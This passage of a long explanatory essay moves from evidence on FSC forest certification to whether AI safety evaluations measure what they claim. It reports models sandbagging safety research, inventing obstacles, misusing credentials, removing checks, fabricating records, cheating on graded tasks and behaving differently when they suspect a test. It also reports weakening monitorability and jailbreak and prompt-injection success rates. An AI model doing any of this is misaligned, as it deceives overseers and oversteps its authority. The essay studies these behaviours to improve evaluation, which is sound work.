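Self-selection is a bigger problem for a government deciding whether to subsidise certification than for someone buying wood. If certificates go only to managers who were already good, the buyer still gets wood from a well-managed forest. To validate the criteria for that buyer, researchers would ideally compare applicants that passed with applicants that failed. The studies below instead compare certified forests with uncertified ones, most of which had probably never applied.

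The measurements must also come from outside the audit, for example from satellites or automatic cameras. Blackman and colleagues describe a study by Peña-Claros and colleagues of corrective action requests at 123 forests in Latin America and the Caribbean. Auditors raised a given issue less often when they renewed certificates than when they first granted them. Like a rising pass rate, the decline could mean that forests had improved or that managers had learned to pass audits.

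The answer also depends on what certified forests are compared with, because certified logging can harm wildlife and still do less harm than uncertified logging. Matias, Cagnacci and Rosalino (2024), in *FSC forest certification effects on biodiversity*, reviewed 57 studies, ten of which compared certified forests with protected or pristine ones. Five of the ten found no difference, four found the certified forests worse and one found them better. Among 29 comparisons with uncertified forests, only three found the certified forests worse.

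### Mammals in central Africa

The strongest evidence in favour of certification comes from Gabon and the Republic of Congo. In *FSC-certified forest management benefits large mammals compared to non-FSC*, Zwerts, Sterck and colleagues (2024) paired seven certified logging concessions with the nearest uncertified ones that had similar terrain and forest. Joeri Zwerts later proposed the FSC's Motion 45. The researchers set up 474 automatic cameras in grids and ran them in both concessions of each pair at the same time, usually for two or three months. The cameras took nearly 1.3 million photographs and recorded 55 mammal species.

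Overall, the cameras recorded mammals 1.5 times as often in the certified concessions. The difference came from the larger animals:

| Body weight | Encounter rate in certified concessions, relative to uncertified |
|---|---|
| Over 100 kg | 2.7 times |
| 30–100 kg | 2.5 times |
| 10–30 kg | 3.5 times |
| Under 10 kg | No difference |

Animals over 10 kg did better in the certified concession in all seven pairs. If each pair were a coin toss, this would happen once in 128 times, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The field teams also found fewer cartridges, snares and hunting camps in the certified concessions. Less hunting could explain the difference, because hunters prefer large animals, which breed slowly.

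Encounter rates reflect how much animals move as well as how many there are. Zwerts and colleagues are probably right that movement alone is unlikely to explain such consistent differences. A more serious limitation is that nobody had set up cameras in these concessions before certification. The seven certified concessions belonged to only five companies, which may have controlled hunting well before they applied.

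The cameras recorded forest elephants 2.5 times as often in the certified concessions. Without earlier measurements, very different histories could explain this ratio. This table uses invented numbers to illustrate some that would.

| Elephants in the certified forest, before and after | Elephants in the uncertified forest, before and after | Did certification help? | Did the manager maintain the elephants? |
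|---|---|---|---|
| 100, then 100 | 100, then 40 | Yes | Yes |
| 100, then 50 | 100, then 20 | Yes | No |
| 100, then 100 | 40, then 40 | No | Yes |
| 250, then 100 | 100, then 40 | No | No |

The FSC's rule requires managers to maintain the values, so the last column determines whether the certificate is true. A manager who loses half the elephants breaks the rule, even if the neighbour loses more. The encounter rates that Zwerts and colleagues reported for large mammals in certified concessions were similar to published rates from protected areas in the region. That makes a severe decline less likely, though the protected areas may have lost animals too.

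Zwerts and colleagues acknowledge that their data also cannot show which of the FSC's requirements made the difference. Certified companies closed old logging roads, banned the transport of wild meat, gave workers other meat to eat and paid for ranger patrols. A company could do all of this without identifying any high conservation values, though the researchers think that setting aside high conservation value areas probably helped as well. The result supports the FSC's requirements as a whole, for large mammals in a region where hunting is the main threat.

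### Tree cover in Mexico and Borneo

Blackman and colleagues found no evidence that certification reduced deforestation in Mexico. They used annual satellite data from 2001 to 2012 for 3,010 forests, 64 of which held a certificate at some point. They followed each forest over time, which removes the effect of any lasting difference in management. They repeated the analysis with only matched forests, and again with only the forests that were certified at some point. None of these analyses showed a statistically significant effect.

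This is weaker evidence against certification than it may appear. The forests were losing only about 0.11% of their area a year, so there was little deforestation to prevent. In the matched sample, the estimated effect was an extra 0.03 percentage points of clearing a year, with a standard error of the same size. The true effect could be anything from a reduction in clearing of roughly a quarter to a large increase. Tree cover is also poor evidence of whether a forest's animals survive.

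Miteva, Loucks and Pattanayak (2015), in *Social and Environmental Impacts of Forest Management Certification in Indonesia*, found a more favourable result in Kalimantan, the Indonesian part of Borneo, where they estimate that certification reduced deforestation by 5 percentage points. They matched 67 villages overlapping four concessions certified between 2005 and 2007 with 33 similar villages in uncertified concessions. For each group, they compared the change in forest cover between 2000 and 2006 with the change between 2006 and 2008.

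That estimate is uncertain. If certification had no effect, a difference at least this large would still turn up about nine times in 100. The published formula also subtracts a two-year change from a six-year change without converting either to an annual rate. If the certified villages lost 1.5 points of forest cover every year and the others lost 1 point, the certified villages' loss would fall from 9 points in the first period to 3 in the second, and the others' from 6 to 2. The formula would show a 2-point benefit from certification, even though neither group's annual rate of loss had changed. Miteva and colleagues do report that forest in the certified concessions recovered faster after 2006, so there may well have been a benefit, but its size is doubtful.

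Miteva and colleagues also found that certification increased "perforated" forest, which lies along the edges of gaps in the interior, by nearly 4 square kilometres per village, probably because of selective logging. The certified concessions may therefore have kept more forest but with more gaps in it, which would affect some species differently from others. They cite earlier research in Kalimantan in which restoring logged forest helped insect-eating birds but harmed fruit-eating ones. They wanted to measure biodiversity directly but had no suitable data, and they conclude that certification's effect on it remains unclear.

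The two studies do not necessarily contradict each other. Certification could plausibly reduce deforestation where loggers and farmers are clearing forest quickly and have no measurable effect where they are clearing little. Either way, researchers can use satellite images to detect missing trees, but not to determine whether a manager protected the right ones.

A Swedish study tested something closer to the FSC's ninth principle. According to Blackman and colleagues, Nordén and colleagues (2015) used government inspection records to test whether certified owners complied better with the regulations on high conservation value areas. The study found that neither FSC certification nor its main rival, the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification, reduced violations. The records covered a single point in time, so the study could not rule out unrecorded differences between owners.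 But if good managers are more likely to apply for certification, this should have made certification look more effective than it was, so the negative result is harder to dismiss.

### Reviews and national totals

Combining studies has not shown whether certified forests are better conserved. Matias and colleagues found 15 studies with enough data to pool, covering mammals, birds and plants in 12 countries. On average, animals and plants were 0.03 standard deviations more abundant in certified forests than in uncertified ones. They call this a neutral effect, but the standard error was 0.33, so the data are compatible with anything from substantial harm (about −0.6) to substantial benefit (about 0.7).

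For mammals alone, the pooled data showed a clear benefit of 0.74 standard deviations. The camera study by Zwerts and colleagues also found a benefit for mammals, but for different species. Certification helped mammals under 5 kg in the pooled data, while the camera study found no difference below 10 kg. More than two-thirds of the pooled results came from Asia and Europe, where hunting may matter less than the condition of the undergrowth or the supply of old trees. If so, a count of large mammals might be a good indicator of how well a forest is conserved in Gabon but not in Portugal.

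*Effectiveness of certification and land tenure interventions to conserve forests* (Doswald, Murat and Prowse, 2025), a review for the Green Climate Fund's evaluation unit, used stricter criteria. It included only studies in developing countries that were designed to identify causal effects. Five of these covered certification, four of the FSC and one of coffee. Among the FSC studies, Miteva and colleagues reported less deforestation, and two others, including a later version of the Mexican study, found no significant effect. The fourth, by Rana and Sills, found some reduction in tree loss in Indonesia, no effect in Gabon and an increase in Brazil. The five studies measured outcomes too differently for their results to be pooled.

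Taylor, Evans and Lindenmayer (2026), in *Forest loss persists despite certification and protection*, compared whole countries between 2013 and 2023. Countries with more certified forest did not lose less of their tree canopy. But suppose a country has certified 10% of its forest, roughly the world average, and certification halves the losses there. If its forests were otherwise alike, its total loss would fall by only 5%, which would be hard to distinguish from the effects of fires and changes in the timber market. Satellites also record canopy loss when foresters fell and replant a plantation. Taylor and colleagues accept that certification may have prevented larger losses. Dröge, Depoorter and colleagues (2025), in *Does forest management certification halt forest loss at country level?*, warn that national figures may hide effects within countries.

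### Whether assessors find the right places

Even a large effect of certification on wildlife would not show that assessors identify high conservation values correctly. A certified company might protect the wrong valley and still have more gorillas than a neighbouring company because it keeps poachers off its roads.

The HCV Network, formerly the High Conservation Value Resource Network, is the organisation best placed to judge assessors, and its criticisms carry some weight because it promotes the approach. It began to license assessors in 2014 because, it said, assessments "were falling short of expectations". It also called their quality "often variable" and warned that this could cause serious social and environmental harm. The assessments are used in agriculture as well as forestry, and the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil helped to set up the licensing scheme. Mistakes in agriculture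 can be harder to reverse, because a company may clear whatever the assessor does not mark for protection.

The HCV Network's scheme tests assessors by reviewing their reports. A newly licensed assessor has two years and three attempts to produce two satisfactory reports, and a fully licensed assessor loses the licence after a single unsatisfactory one. This gives assessors a strong reason to write good reports, and a reviewer can catch an assessor who consulted no villagers or used an outdated species list. But a thorough, well-argued report can still omit a rare orchid that nobody noticed.

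The HCV Network analysed its reviews and found that assessors who had taken its course for lead assessors were less likely to produce an unsatisfactory report, which it saw as encouraging. The course may have made them better at finding conservation values, or only better at writing reports that pass review, much as some of the coaching that Cronbach and Meehl discussed only raises test scores. Self-selection may also explain part of the difference, since conscientious assessors are probably more willing to take a course.

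Outsiders have trouble checking the reviewers' judgements. The HCV Network publishes summaries only of satisfactory reports, so a researcher can't easily compare reports that passed with those that failed.

A direct test would have two teams independently map the conservation values in the same forest. Wherever the maps differed, one team would be wrong. Ecologists would also have to survey some of the land that neither team marked, to find values that both missed. Reviewing reports cannot replace this fieldwork, because the evidence of a missed value is in the forest.

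Camera studies could provide a cheaper test for some values. Zwerts and colleagues placed their cameras in regular grids to sample each area representatively. A similar study could put half the cameras inside the areas that assessors had marked for rare mammals and half in similar forest outside them. If the marked areas had no more rare mammals than the forest outside, that would cast doubt on the assessors' criteria, even if the concession as a whole was well conserved.

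Senior, Brown and colleagues (2015) judged in *Increasing the Scientific Evidence Base in the "High Conservation Value" (HCV) Approach* that the science behind the approach was "not well developed" and that few academics knew of it. By then, certifiers had been applying the FSC's rule for 16 years.

### Why the evidence came late

The earliest study Matias and colleagues could include dates from 2004, five years after the rule took effect. Miteva and colleagues described their 2015 paper as the first statistically rigorous evaluation of certification in Kalimantan. In 2021, the FSC commissioned an evaluation of its effect on biodiversity in Gabon. The camera study appeared in 2024, 25 years after the rule took effect.

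Wildlife takes years to respond to better management, so some delay in evaluating certification was unavoidable, but poor records made it longer. Blackman and colleagues had to drop 37 of Mexico's 101 certified forests because they could not match them to other records or determine when their certificates began and ended. Miteva and colleagues left out Sumatra's only early FSC concession, presumably PT Diamond Raya, because they had no reliable map of its original boundary. In 2025 Dröge and colleagues still lacked detailed public data on where certified forests are.

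Miteva and colleagues blame the design of the FSC's programme, which did not require detailed data collection, and urge the FSC to make data collection part of certification. This would have been useful from the start. A tiger count in 2001, for example, would have given later auditors at PT Diamond Raya a baseline.

Researchers have studied several of the six values much less than they have studied mammals and tree cover. Village records from Kalimantan suggest that people near certified concessions had fewer respiratory infections and less malnutrition, but health is only loosely related to whether a community can still meet its basic needs from the forest. To test whether certification protects the remaining values, researchers would have to measure erosion below certified slopes and ask villagers whether their burial grounds are still accessible and undisturbed.

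## Whether AI evaluations measure safety

Researchers who study certified forests disagree about methods, but most would accept that a forest is better conserved if it keeps its elephants. AI evaluators have no similarly clear outcome to count. Developers, governments and journalists all cite tests of AI systems as evidence of safety, but they often mean different properties by "safety".

### Four meanings of "safe"

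People who call an AI system safe may mean that it lacks a dangerous capability, such as the ability to break into company networks. They may mean that it does not tend to misbehave, for example by deceiving its users or going beyond its task. They may mean that its safeguards prevent it from helping a criminal who asks. Or they may mean that the developer running it has sound practices for testing it, monitoring it and switching it off.

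A system can be safe in one of these senses and not in another. In November 2026, OpenAI released a model called GPT-6.2 Astra. The company's safety report, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, rates the model's hacking ability as "Critical". OpenAI's case for releasing it therefore has to rest on the model's behaviour, the safeguards and the company's own conduct, rather than on a lack of capability.

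A tester therefore has to report on each property separately. The security company Gray Swan compares leading models on 17 measures, and the Bulgarian news report *Някои AI модели лъжат, за да постигнат по-високи резултати* (Fakti.bg) gives results for two of them. The first is how often a model cheats to get a better score on its task, which ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The second is how often an attacker can change a model's behaviour by slipping instructions into a request. These attacks worked 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. An average of all 17 measures could hide a very poor result on one of them, as the points system in Pará could.

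Each meaning also needs its own kind of validation:

| Meaning of "safe" | Typical test | Evidence that would validate the test |
|---|---|---|
| Lacks a dangerous capability | Evaluators set the model hacking tasks | Models that fail still fail when skilled people try again with more time and better tools |
| Does not tend to misbehave | Evaluators put the model in a tempting situation and count its lapses | The rate of lapses matches the rate in records of real use |
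| Has safeguards that hold | Experts try to get round the safeguards | Models that resist the experts for longer also resist real attackers for longer |
| Has a developer with sound practices | Auditors read documents and interview staff | Developers that pass later have fewer serious incidents |

### Proving that a model can do something

A model has a capability if at least one way of using it works, so a single success proves the capability. A failure may only mean that the evaluator wrote a poor prompt, supplied the wrong tools or stopped too early.

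In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, showed that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra could break into Zero Energy, a simulated company network. Specialists had reviewed the network's security design, and nobody had planted a way to break in, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had spent five months building the network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through.

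In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur describes a test in which models started on a computer with network access but no login. They had to recover a scrambled form of the password for the administrator account controlling the research department's machines. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 that it finished, and an unrelated fault cut the twelfth short. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. The median successful run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

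The models succeeded in all 23 completed runs, which luck cannot explain, but the result holds only under the conditions of the test. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists many of these conditions. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. Nobody was defending the network, and one group of Windows protections was off because it did not work well in the simulation. The network was small and had no real users. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. AISI therefore proved that the models can take over a hardened network of this kind from a foothold inside it. The test did not show whether they could gain that foothold, and AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

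Those conditions made the task easier than a real attack, but others may have made it harder than necessary. AISI thinks better supporting software, a larger budget or a human partner could improve the models' results, which it describes as a minimum.

GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are much harder to interpret. The model may lack the skill, or it may have needed another week. A zero on a hard test has the same ambiguity. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives results for hacking challenges on real software and hardware:

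| Label of the challenge | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on the Hard challenges than on the Medium ones. That may be noise, or the labels may not match how difficult the challenges are for these models. If they don't match, the zeros in the last row are a poor guide to how far either model is from solving an Elite challenge.

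Sometimes the test itself is broken. One of AISI's hacking evaluations was impossible to solve because of a configuration error, so the model's failure was no evidence of inability. (The model tried to cheat by running code on an outside internet service to get into the institute's systems, and set off a security alert.)

A model may also perform worse on an evaluation than it is able to. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by thezvi, quotes passages saying that OpenAI researchers noticed the model abandoning working solutions and reporting imaginary obstacles when it worked on safety research. The researchers then gave it matched programming tasks, described either as work to improve AI capabilities or as safety research. It completed about 16% of the scored items under the capabilities description and about 10% under the safety description. Marcus Williams, commenting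 on the result, saw no evidence of a strategy. He thought a simpler explanation was that the model found the tasks suspicious and did not want to refuse openly. Whatever the reason, an evaluator who saw only the 10% result would have underestimated the model's ability.

A model's success on a test can also mislead, though in fewer ways than a failure. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a post on a company blog, reports that the model scored 100% on a public test of exploiting software flaws but 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The newer flaws may be harder, or the older ones may have been in the model's training data. In either case, the 100% proves that the model can exploit those particular flaws, but not that it has the general skill the test's name suggests.

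For a certifier, this makes a claim that a model lacks a capability easy to refute and hard to support. How strongly a failure to find the capability supports the claim depends on how hard the evaluators tried, and therefore on how much time the developer gave them. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, five business days with an Astra model before release, but SecureBio got four. According to a voluntary standard for evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. The short deadline greatly weakens the evidence that the model lacks any ability SecureBio did not find, though it would hardly have mattered if SecureBio had found a dangerous ability on the first morning.

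Evaluators could measure how reliable their negative results are. They might take models that failed a test a year ago, give each to a new team with ten times the budget, and calculate the share that now pass. That share would be a minimum estimate of how often the test, rather than the model, had caused the failure.

### What benchmarks measure

Most published tests of language models are benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined whether benchmark developers give readers reason to think their benchmarks measure what they claim to. The team began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, mostly from 2018 to 2024. A keyword search left 2,189, and an AI model reduced these to 522. Then 29 experts read these, kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and answered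 21 questions about each.

About 78% of the papers defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, so only about 41% of all the papers had a definition the field widely accepts. Bean and colleagues note that benchmarks for alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as people intend, often try to measure contested notions such as "harmlessness". Cronbach and Meehl saw the same problem in "aggressiveness".

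Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 28.5% used only artificial ones, such as questions about what the characters in an invented conversation believe. About 39% relied at least partly on material that was easy to get, which can make a test narrower than its name suggests. For example, exam writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple when students can't use calculators, so a model's score on such an exam would not predict how it handles larger numbers. A test can also measure more than it is meant to. About 21% of the benchmarks required answers in a strict format, so a model that knew the answer could lose marks for formatting it incorrectly.

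Only 16% of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. The rest gave readers no way to tell whether a model that scored 71% was really better than one that scored 69%. Just over half (53.4%) offered some evidence of validity, but that includes papers that only suggested their design captured users' intentions better. Fewer than a third compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting.

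These percentages are approximate. Two experts read the same paper in 46 cases, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The review covers academic benchmarks, only about 36 of which concerned alignment, so developers' private tests could be better or worse. A benchmark may well be valid even if nobody has shown that it is. Bean and colleagues measured how often researchers had checked for validity, which is the first thing a certifier would need to know before using a benchmark.

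### From the test to real use

The most direct way to check a test of behaviour is to compare its results with what the same model does in ordinary work. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen published such a comparison for OpenAI in November 2026, which Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) summarises. They ran six models through a safety test called "Respecting warnings" and compared the success rates with those in similar situations from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool.

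All six models did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. People usually fear the reverse, that a model will behave well in the test and badly afterwards.

Hsu and Arnesen traced the gap partly to how the models interpreted the test. The models' written reasoning mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, against 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases. The overall success rate was 46.1%, but it rose to 61.3% when a model correctly identified the test as being about respecting warnings. It fell to 22.8% when a model mistook it for a test of resisting malicious instructions, presumably because the model treated the warning as one of those instructions and ignored it.

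Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match tests and real cases only roughly, and that they studied only six models. Their result still weakens a common defence of imperfect tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) treats test scores as proxies that remain useful for comparing models. Such comparisons would be reliable if every model's score were off by the same amount, but in this study the error varied by as much as 27 points. Suppose one model succeeds in 60% of test runs and another in 40%. If the first has the smallest gap in the study and the second the largest, their success rates in real use would be about 70% and 77%, and the test would have ranked them in the wrong order.

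OpenAI also gives AI agents a large computing budget and has them search for failures. According to Infobae, the agents have found models that used other people's credentials to finish a task, removed checks that blocked them, and fabricated records without telling the user. A search like this can prove that a behaviour occurs, much as Zero Energy proved a capability, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how often users will encounter the behaviour, because the agents look for the worst cases.

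Records of real use are the closest thing to a reference standard for a model's tendencies, but they are only as reliable as the monitoring that produces them. Developers commonly use one AI model to review another's actions and written reasoning. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that let monitors catch misconduct are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. If a test and a monitor miss the same misconduct, their results will agree, just as two forest auditors will agree if both rely on the manager's species list.

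Evaluators acknowledge the limits of their results. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is very hard to ensure that results mean much outside the test settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, thinks researchers have not yet worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI properly. Each step from single models to whole systems, and then to groups of interacting agents, adds sources of variation.

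### When a model recognises the test

A forest manager who knows the date of an audit can tidy the office but cannot restore a lost owl population in time. A model, however, can change its behaviour from one moment to the next. If it behaves differently when it suspects a test, its results mainly describe how it behaves when it suspects one.

Let *t* be the share of runs in which the model suspects a test, *a* how often it misbehaves in those runs, and *b* how often it misbehaves in the others. Then

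rate of misbehaviour = *t*·*a* + (1 − *t*)·*b*

The table applies this to three invented models. Each suspects a test in 90% of test runs and 10% of real cases.

| | *a* | *b* | Rate in the test | Rate in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1% | 20% | 2.9% | 18.1% |
| Model B | 20% | 1% | 18.1% | 2.9% |
| Model C | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The test ranks A first and B last, the reverse of the correct order. Only model C's result is accurate, because its suspicions don't affect its behavior.

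In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task that invites cheating. In some runs, the instructions began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour. The line cut the share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut from 34% to 7%. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. The true effect on Fable 5.2 could be larger, since the model may have suspected a test in some of the runs without the line.

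Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an Anthropic experiment that produced the opposite pattern. Researchers deliberately trained a version of Claude on badly designed tasks that rewarded cheating. The model then cheated on graded tasks but refused ordinary users' harmful requests as firmly as the normal version did. It complied with harmful requests only when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader visible. An evaluator who used a visible grader would have thought the model far more dangerous to ordinary users than it was.

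An evaluator who knew which runs the model had taken for tests could in principle estimate *a* and *b* separately, but would need enough runs of both kinds, and runs that the model does not take for tests are becoming scarce. In one set of tests before release, AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The figure appears in 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). At that rate, 500 runs would leave only 20 in which the model did not raise the possibility. Those 20 might be unrepresentative, because the model may have suspected a test without saying so, or the scenarios may have been unusually dull.

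A model can consider whether it is being tested without believing that it is, or acting on that belief. Anthropic tried to measure how often awareness of being tested affected a model's actions by examining its internal states as well as its words, and cheema discusses the results in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026). In 43% of transcripts from an automated audit, the examiners connected the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models. But Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much, so readers don't know whether to adjust the scores up or down.

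Anthropic acknowledged that the model's suspicions make its real-world behaviour harder to predict, according to Help Net Security's report on the release in November 2026. In a stronger statement quoted by NPR, OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam wrote that models are becoming so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" where they believe nobody is watching. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) calls this awareness a "standing confounder" in tests for scheming, in which a model hides its real aims from the people overseeing it. This means a clean score might reflect either good aims or the model recognising the test.

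More realistic tests help for a while. OpenAI has built simulations from real anonymised conversations, but a model can still notice when a simulated tool gives inconsistent answers, and newer models may recognise test settings that older ones took for real. Instead of hiding the test, evaluators can measure how much a model's behaviour changes when it thinks it is being tested, as peralice did with one added line. If a model behaved the same either way across many kinds of task, evaluators would have some reason to trust its other results.

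### Whether safeguards hold

Safeguards are meant to stop people from misusing a capability that the model has. A jailbreak is a way round them, and a universal jailbreak works for many different requests. In December 2025 the UK government announced that AISI's testers had found a way past the safeguards of every system they had tried. But the time needed to find a universal jailbreak had increased about 40 times between generations of models, from minutes to several hours.

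Safeguard tests can prove failure but not success, unlike capability tests, which can prove that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one. One jailbreak proves that the safeguards can fail, but a week without one does not prove that they hold. Measuring how long a jailbreak takes is therefore more useful than recording a pass. If that time rises from ten minutes to nearly seven hours, a bored teenager will probably give up, but a skilled criminal will still get through in a working day.

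OpenAI also counts refusals, and found that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of a test set of hacking requests that use jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a clear improvement, but it is hard to tell how much protection it provides. If an attacker could make 20 independent attempts, each with an 8.5% chance of working, at least one would work 83% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky, so the true chance could be much lower. It could also be higher if attackers invent methods that are not in the test set.

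OpenAI re-tests its models on jailbreaks from earlier rounds, which will reveal old weaknesses that have returned. This is useful because safeguards do get worse between versions. According to the safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra and its sister model Sol, both had become less resistant to jailbreaks, and OpenAI adjusted which risky requests they refuse. OpenAI could validate its refusal rate by checking whether outsiders take longer after release to find a jailbreak in models with higher rates.

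### Whether the developer is careful

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that even rigorous tests of models in isolation cannot establish all of a developer's safety claims, because risk also comes from computing hardware and from how the company is run. A model can also do harm without being released to the public. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had taken a model offline after serious problems arose when its own staff used it (thezvi, *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*).

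Auditors can examine a company's records and interview its staff, but they have little to measure them against. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) explains that AI auditing lacks the established tools, metrics and expertise of auditing in finance or healthcare. Developers often treat documentation as optional because they are in a hurry. Even complete documents might not show that a company is safe, because its managers could ignore the warnings in them. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned over what he saw as a lack of care at AI companies. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by thezvi, quotes him arguing that people need to look deeper than specific rules or new laws, to culture.

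It is hard to validate an audit of AI companies' practices in the natural way, by checking whether companies that pass have fewer incidents. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, too few for a convincing comparison, and they find and disclose most of the incidents themselves. Suppose one company watches all its models closely and reports twelve incidents, while another watches few of its models and reports two. The second company would look safer even though its practices are worse. An outside body would need to investigate both companies in the same way to make their incident counts comparable.

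### Decisions based on imperfect tests

Developers have still acted on test results. On 28 September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

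OpenAI gave up a product launch, so it evidently believed the results. Outsiders cannot tell whether the results were right, because the model never went into public use, and the comparison with Codex records suggests that models sometimes do worse in tests than in real work. But if the tests were too harsh, customers only had to wait until November for GPT-6.2 Astra, whereas ignoring an accurate result would have released a deceptive model to the public. A test that is too weak to support a certificate may therefore be good enough to justify a delay. Cronbach and Meehl's warning against basing terminal decisions on unvalidated tests does not rule this out, because a developer can retrain a shelved model and test it again.

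If a developer keeps adjusting a model until it passes a test, the pass may show only that the model has learned the test. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* includes alignment testing among the steps for models that OpenAI staff will use, so the same tests may influence a model several times before release. On most alignment tests, GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra, but it showed more signs of recognising that it was being evaluated. thezvi expects tests to become more misleading over time and reads the similar scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground. That reading goes beyond the evidence, since recognising a test can raise or lower a model's score. But the increased signs of recognition are a good reason not to take the similar scores as a sign that nothing has changed.

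Conrad Stosz, who chairs an industry group of evaluators, told NPR that it is hard to say at any given time whether the evaluations are sufficient, but he counts their results among the best evidence about the safety of AI models. Mallen has doubts about results outside the test setting, but he thinks researchers now have fairly strong evidence that when current models cheat on a task, they are not pursuing a long-term goal beyond it. This claim is much narrower than "the model is safe", and evaluators can state what would refute it.

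## Proposed standards and laws for auditing AI

Evaluators may prefer narrow claims that they can defend, but buyers and governments want to know whether an AI system is safe. Researchers, standards bodies and legislators have proposed several ways for outside evaluators to check. The proposed rules can set criteria for the system's safety, the developer's practices, or the evaluator's independence, access and methods.

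| Proposal or law | Status in December 2026 | What its criteria mainly cover |
|---|---|---|
| AI Assurance Levels | Research proposal | The auditor's access, methods and confidence |
| AEF-1 | Voluntary standard | The terms on which an evaluator works |
| An oversight board for AI auditors | Research proposal | The quality of audits |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | In use since 2023 | The developer's management |
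| First European standard for the EU's AI Act | Published in July 2026 | The developer's quality controls |
| White House accord | First deadline on 31 December 2026 | The developer's internal controls |
| California's SB 813 | In effect from January 2027 | The verifier's competence, independence and methods |
| California's AB 1405 | Registration compulsory from 2029 | The auditor's independence and reporting |

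None of these standards and laws sets a threshold for safety itself, such as a maximum rate of misbehaviour or a level of hacking ability above which a company may not release a model. An auditor who followed all of them would learn a lot about how a company manages risk, but would still have to decide how much risk is too much.

### Four levels of assurance

The most detailed proposal comes from Brundage and colleagues, who define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that describe how confident an auditor is in a conclusion about a company's safety and security. At higher levels, the auditor spends longer, has access to more information and accepts fewer claims without checking them. The proposal's cost estimates are very rough.

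| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can catch | What the auditor can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months; queries the model from outside and sees a few internal documents | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out | Capabilities that take skill to bring out; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months; partial access to the model's internals, company records and staff | Cherry-picked test results; gaps between policy and practice | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
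| AAL-3 (high) | Several years; full access and continuous monitoring | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous; several separate teams, who also inspect the hardware | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

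Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for the most capable AI systems and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought auditors could already work at AAL-1 and might manage AAL-2 by the middle of the year. They thought the top two levels could not be reached before 2027, even with large investments.

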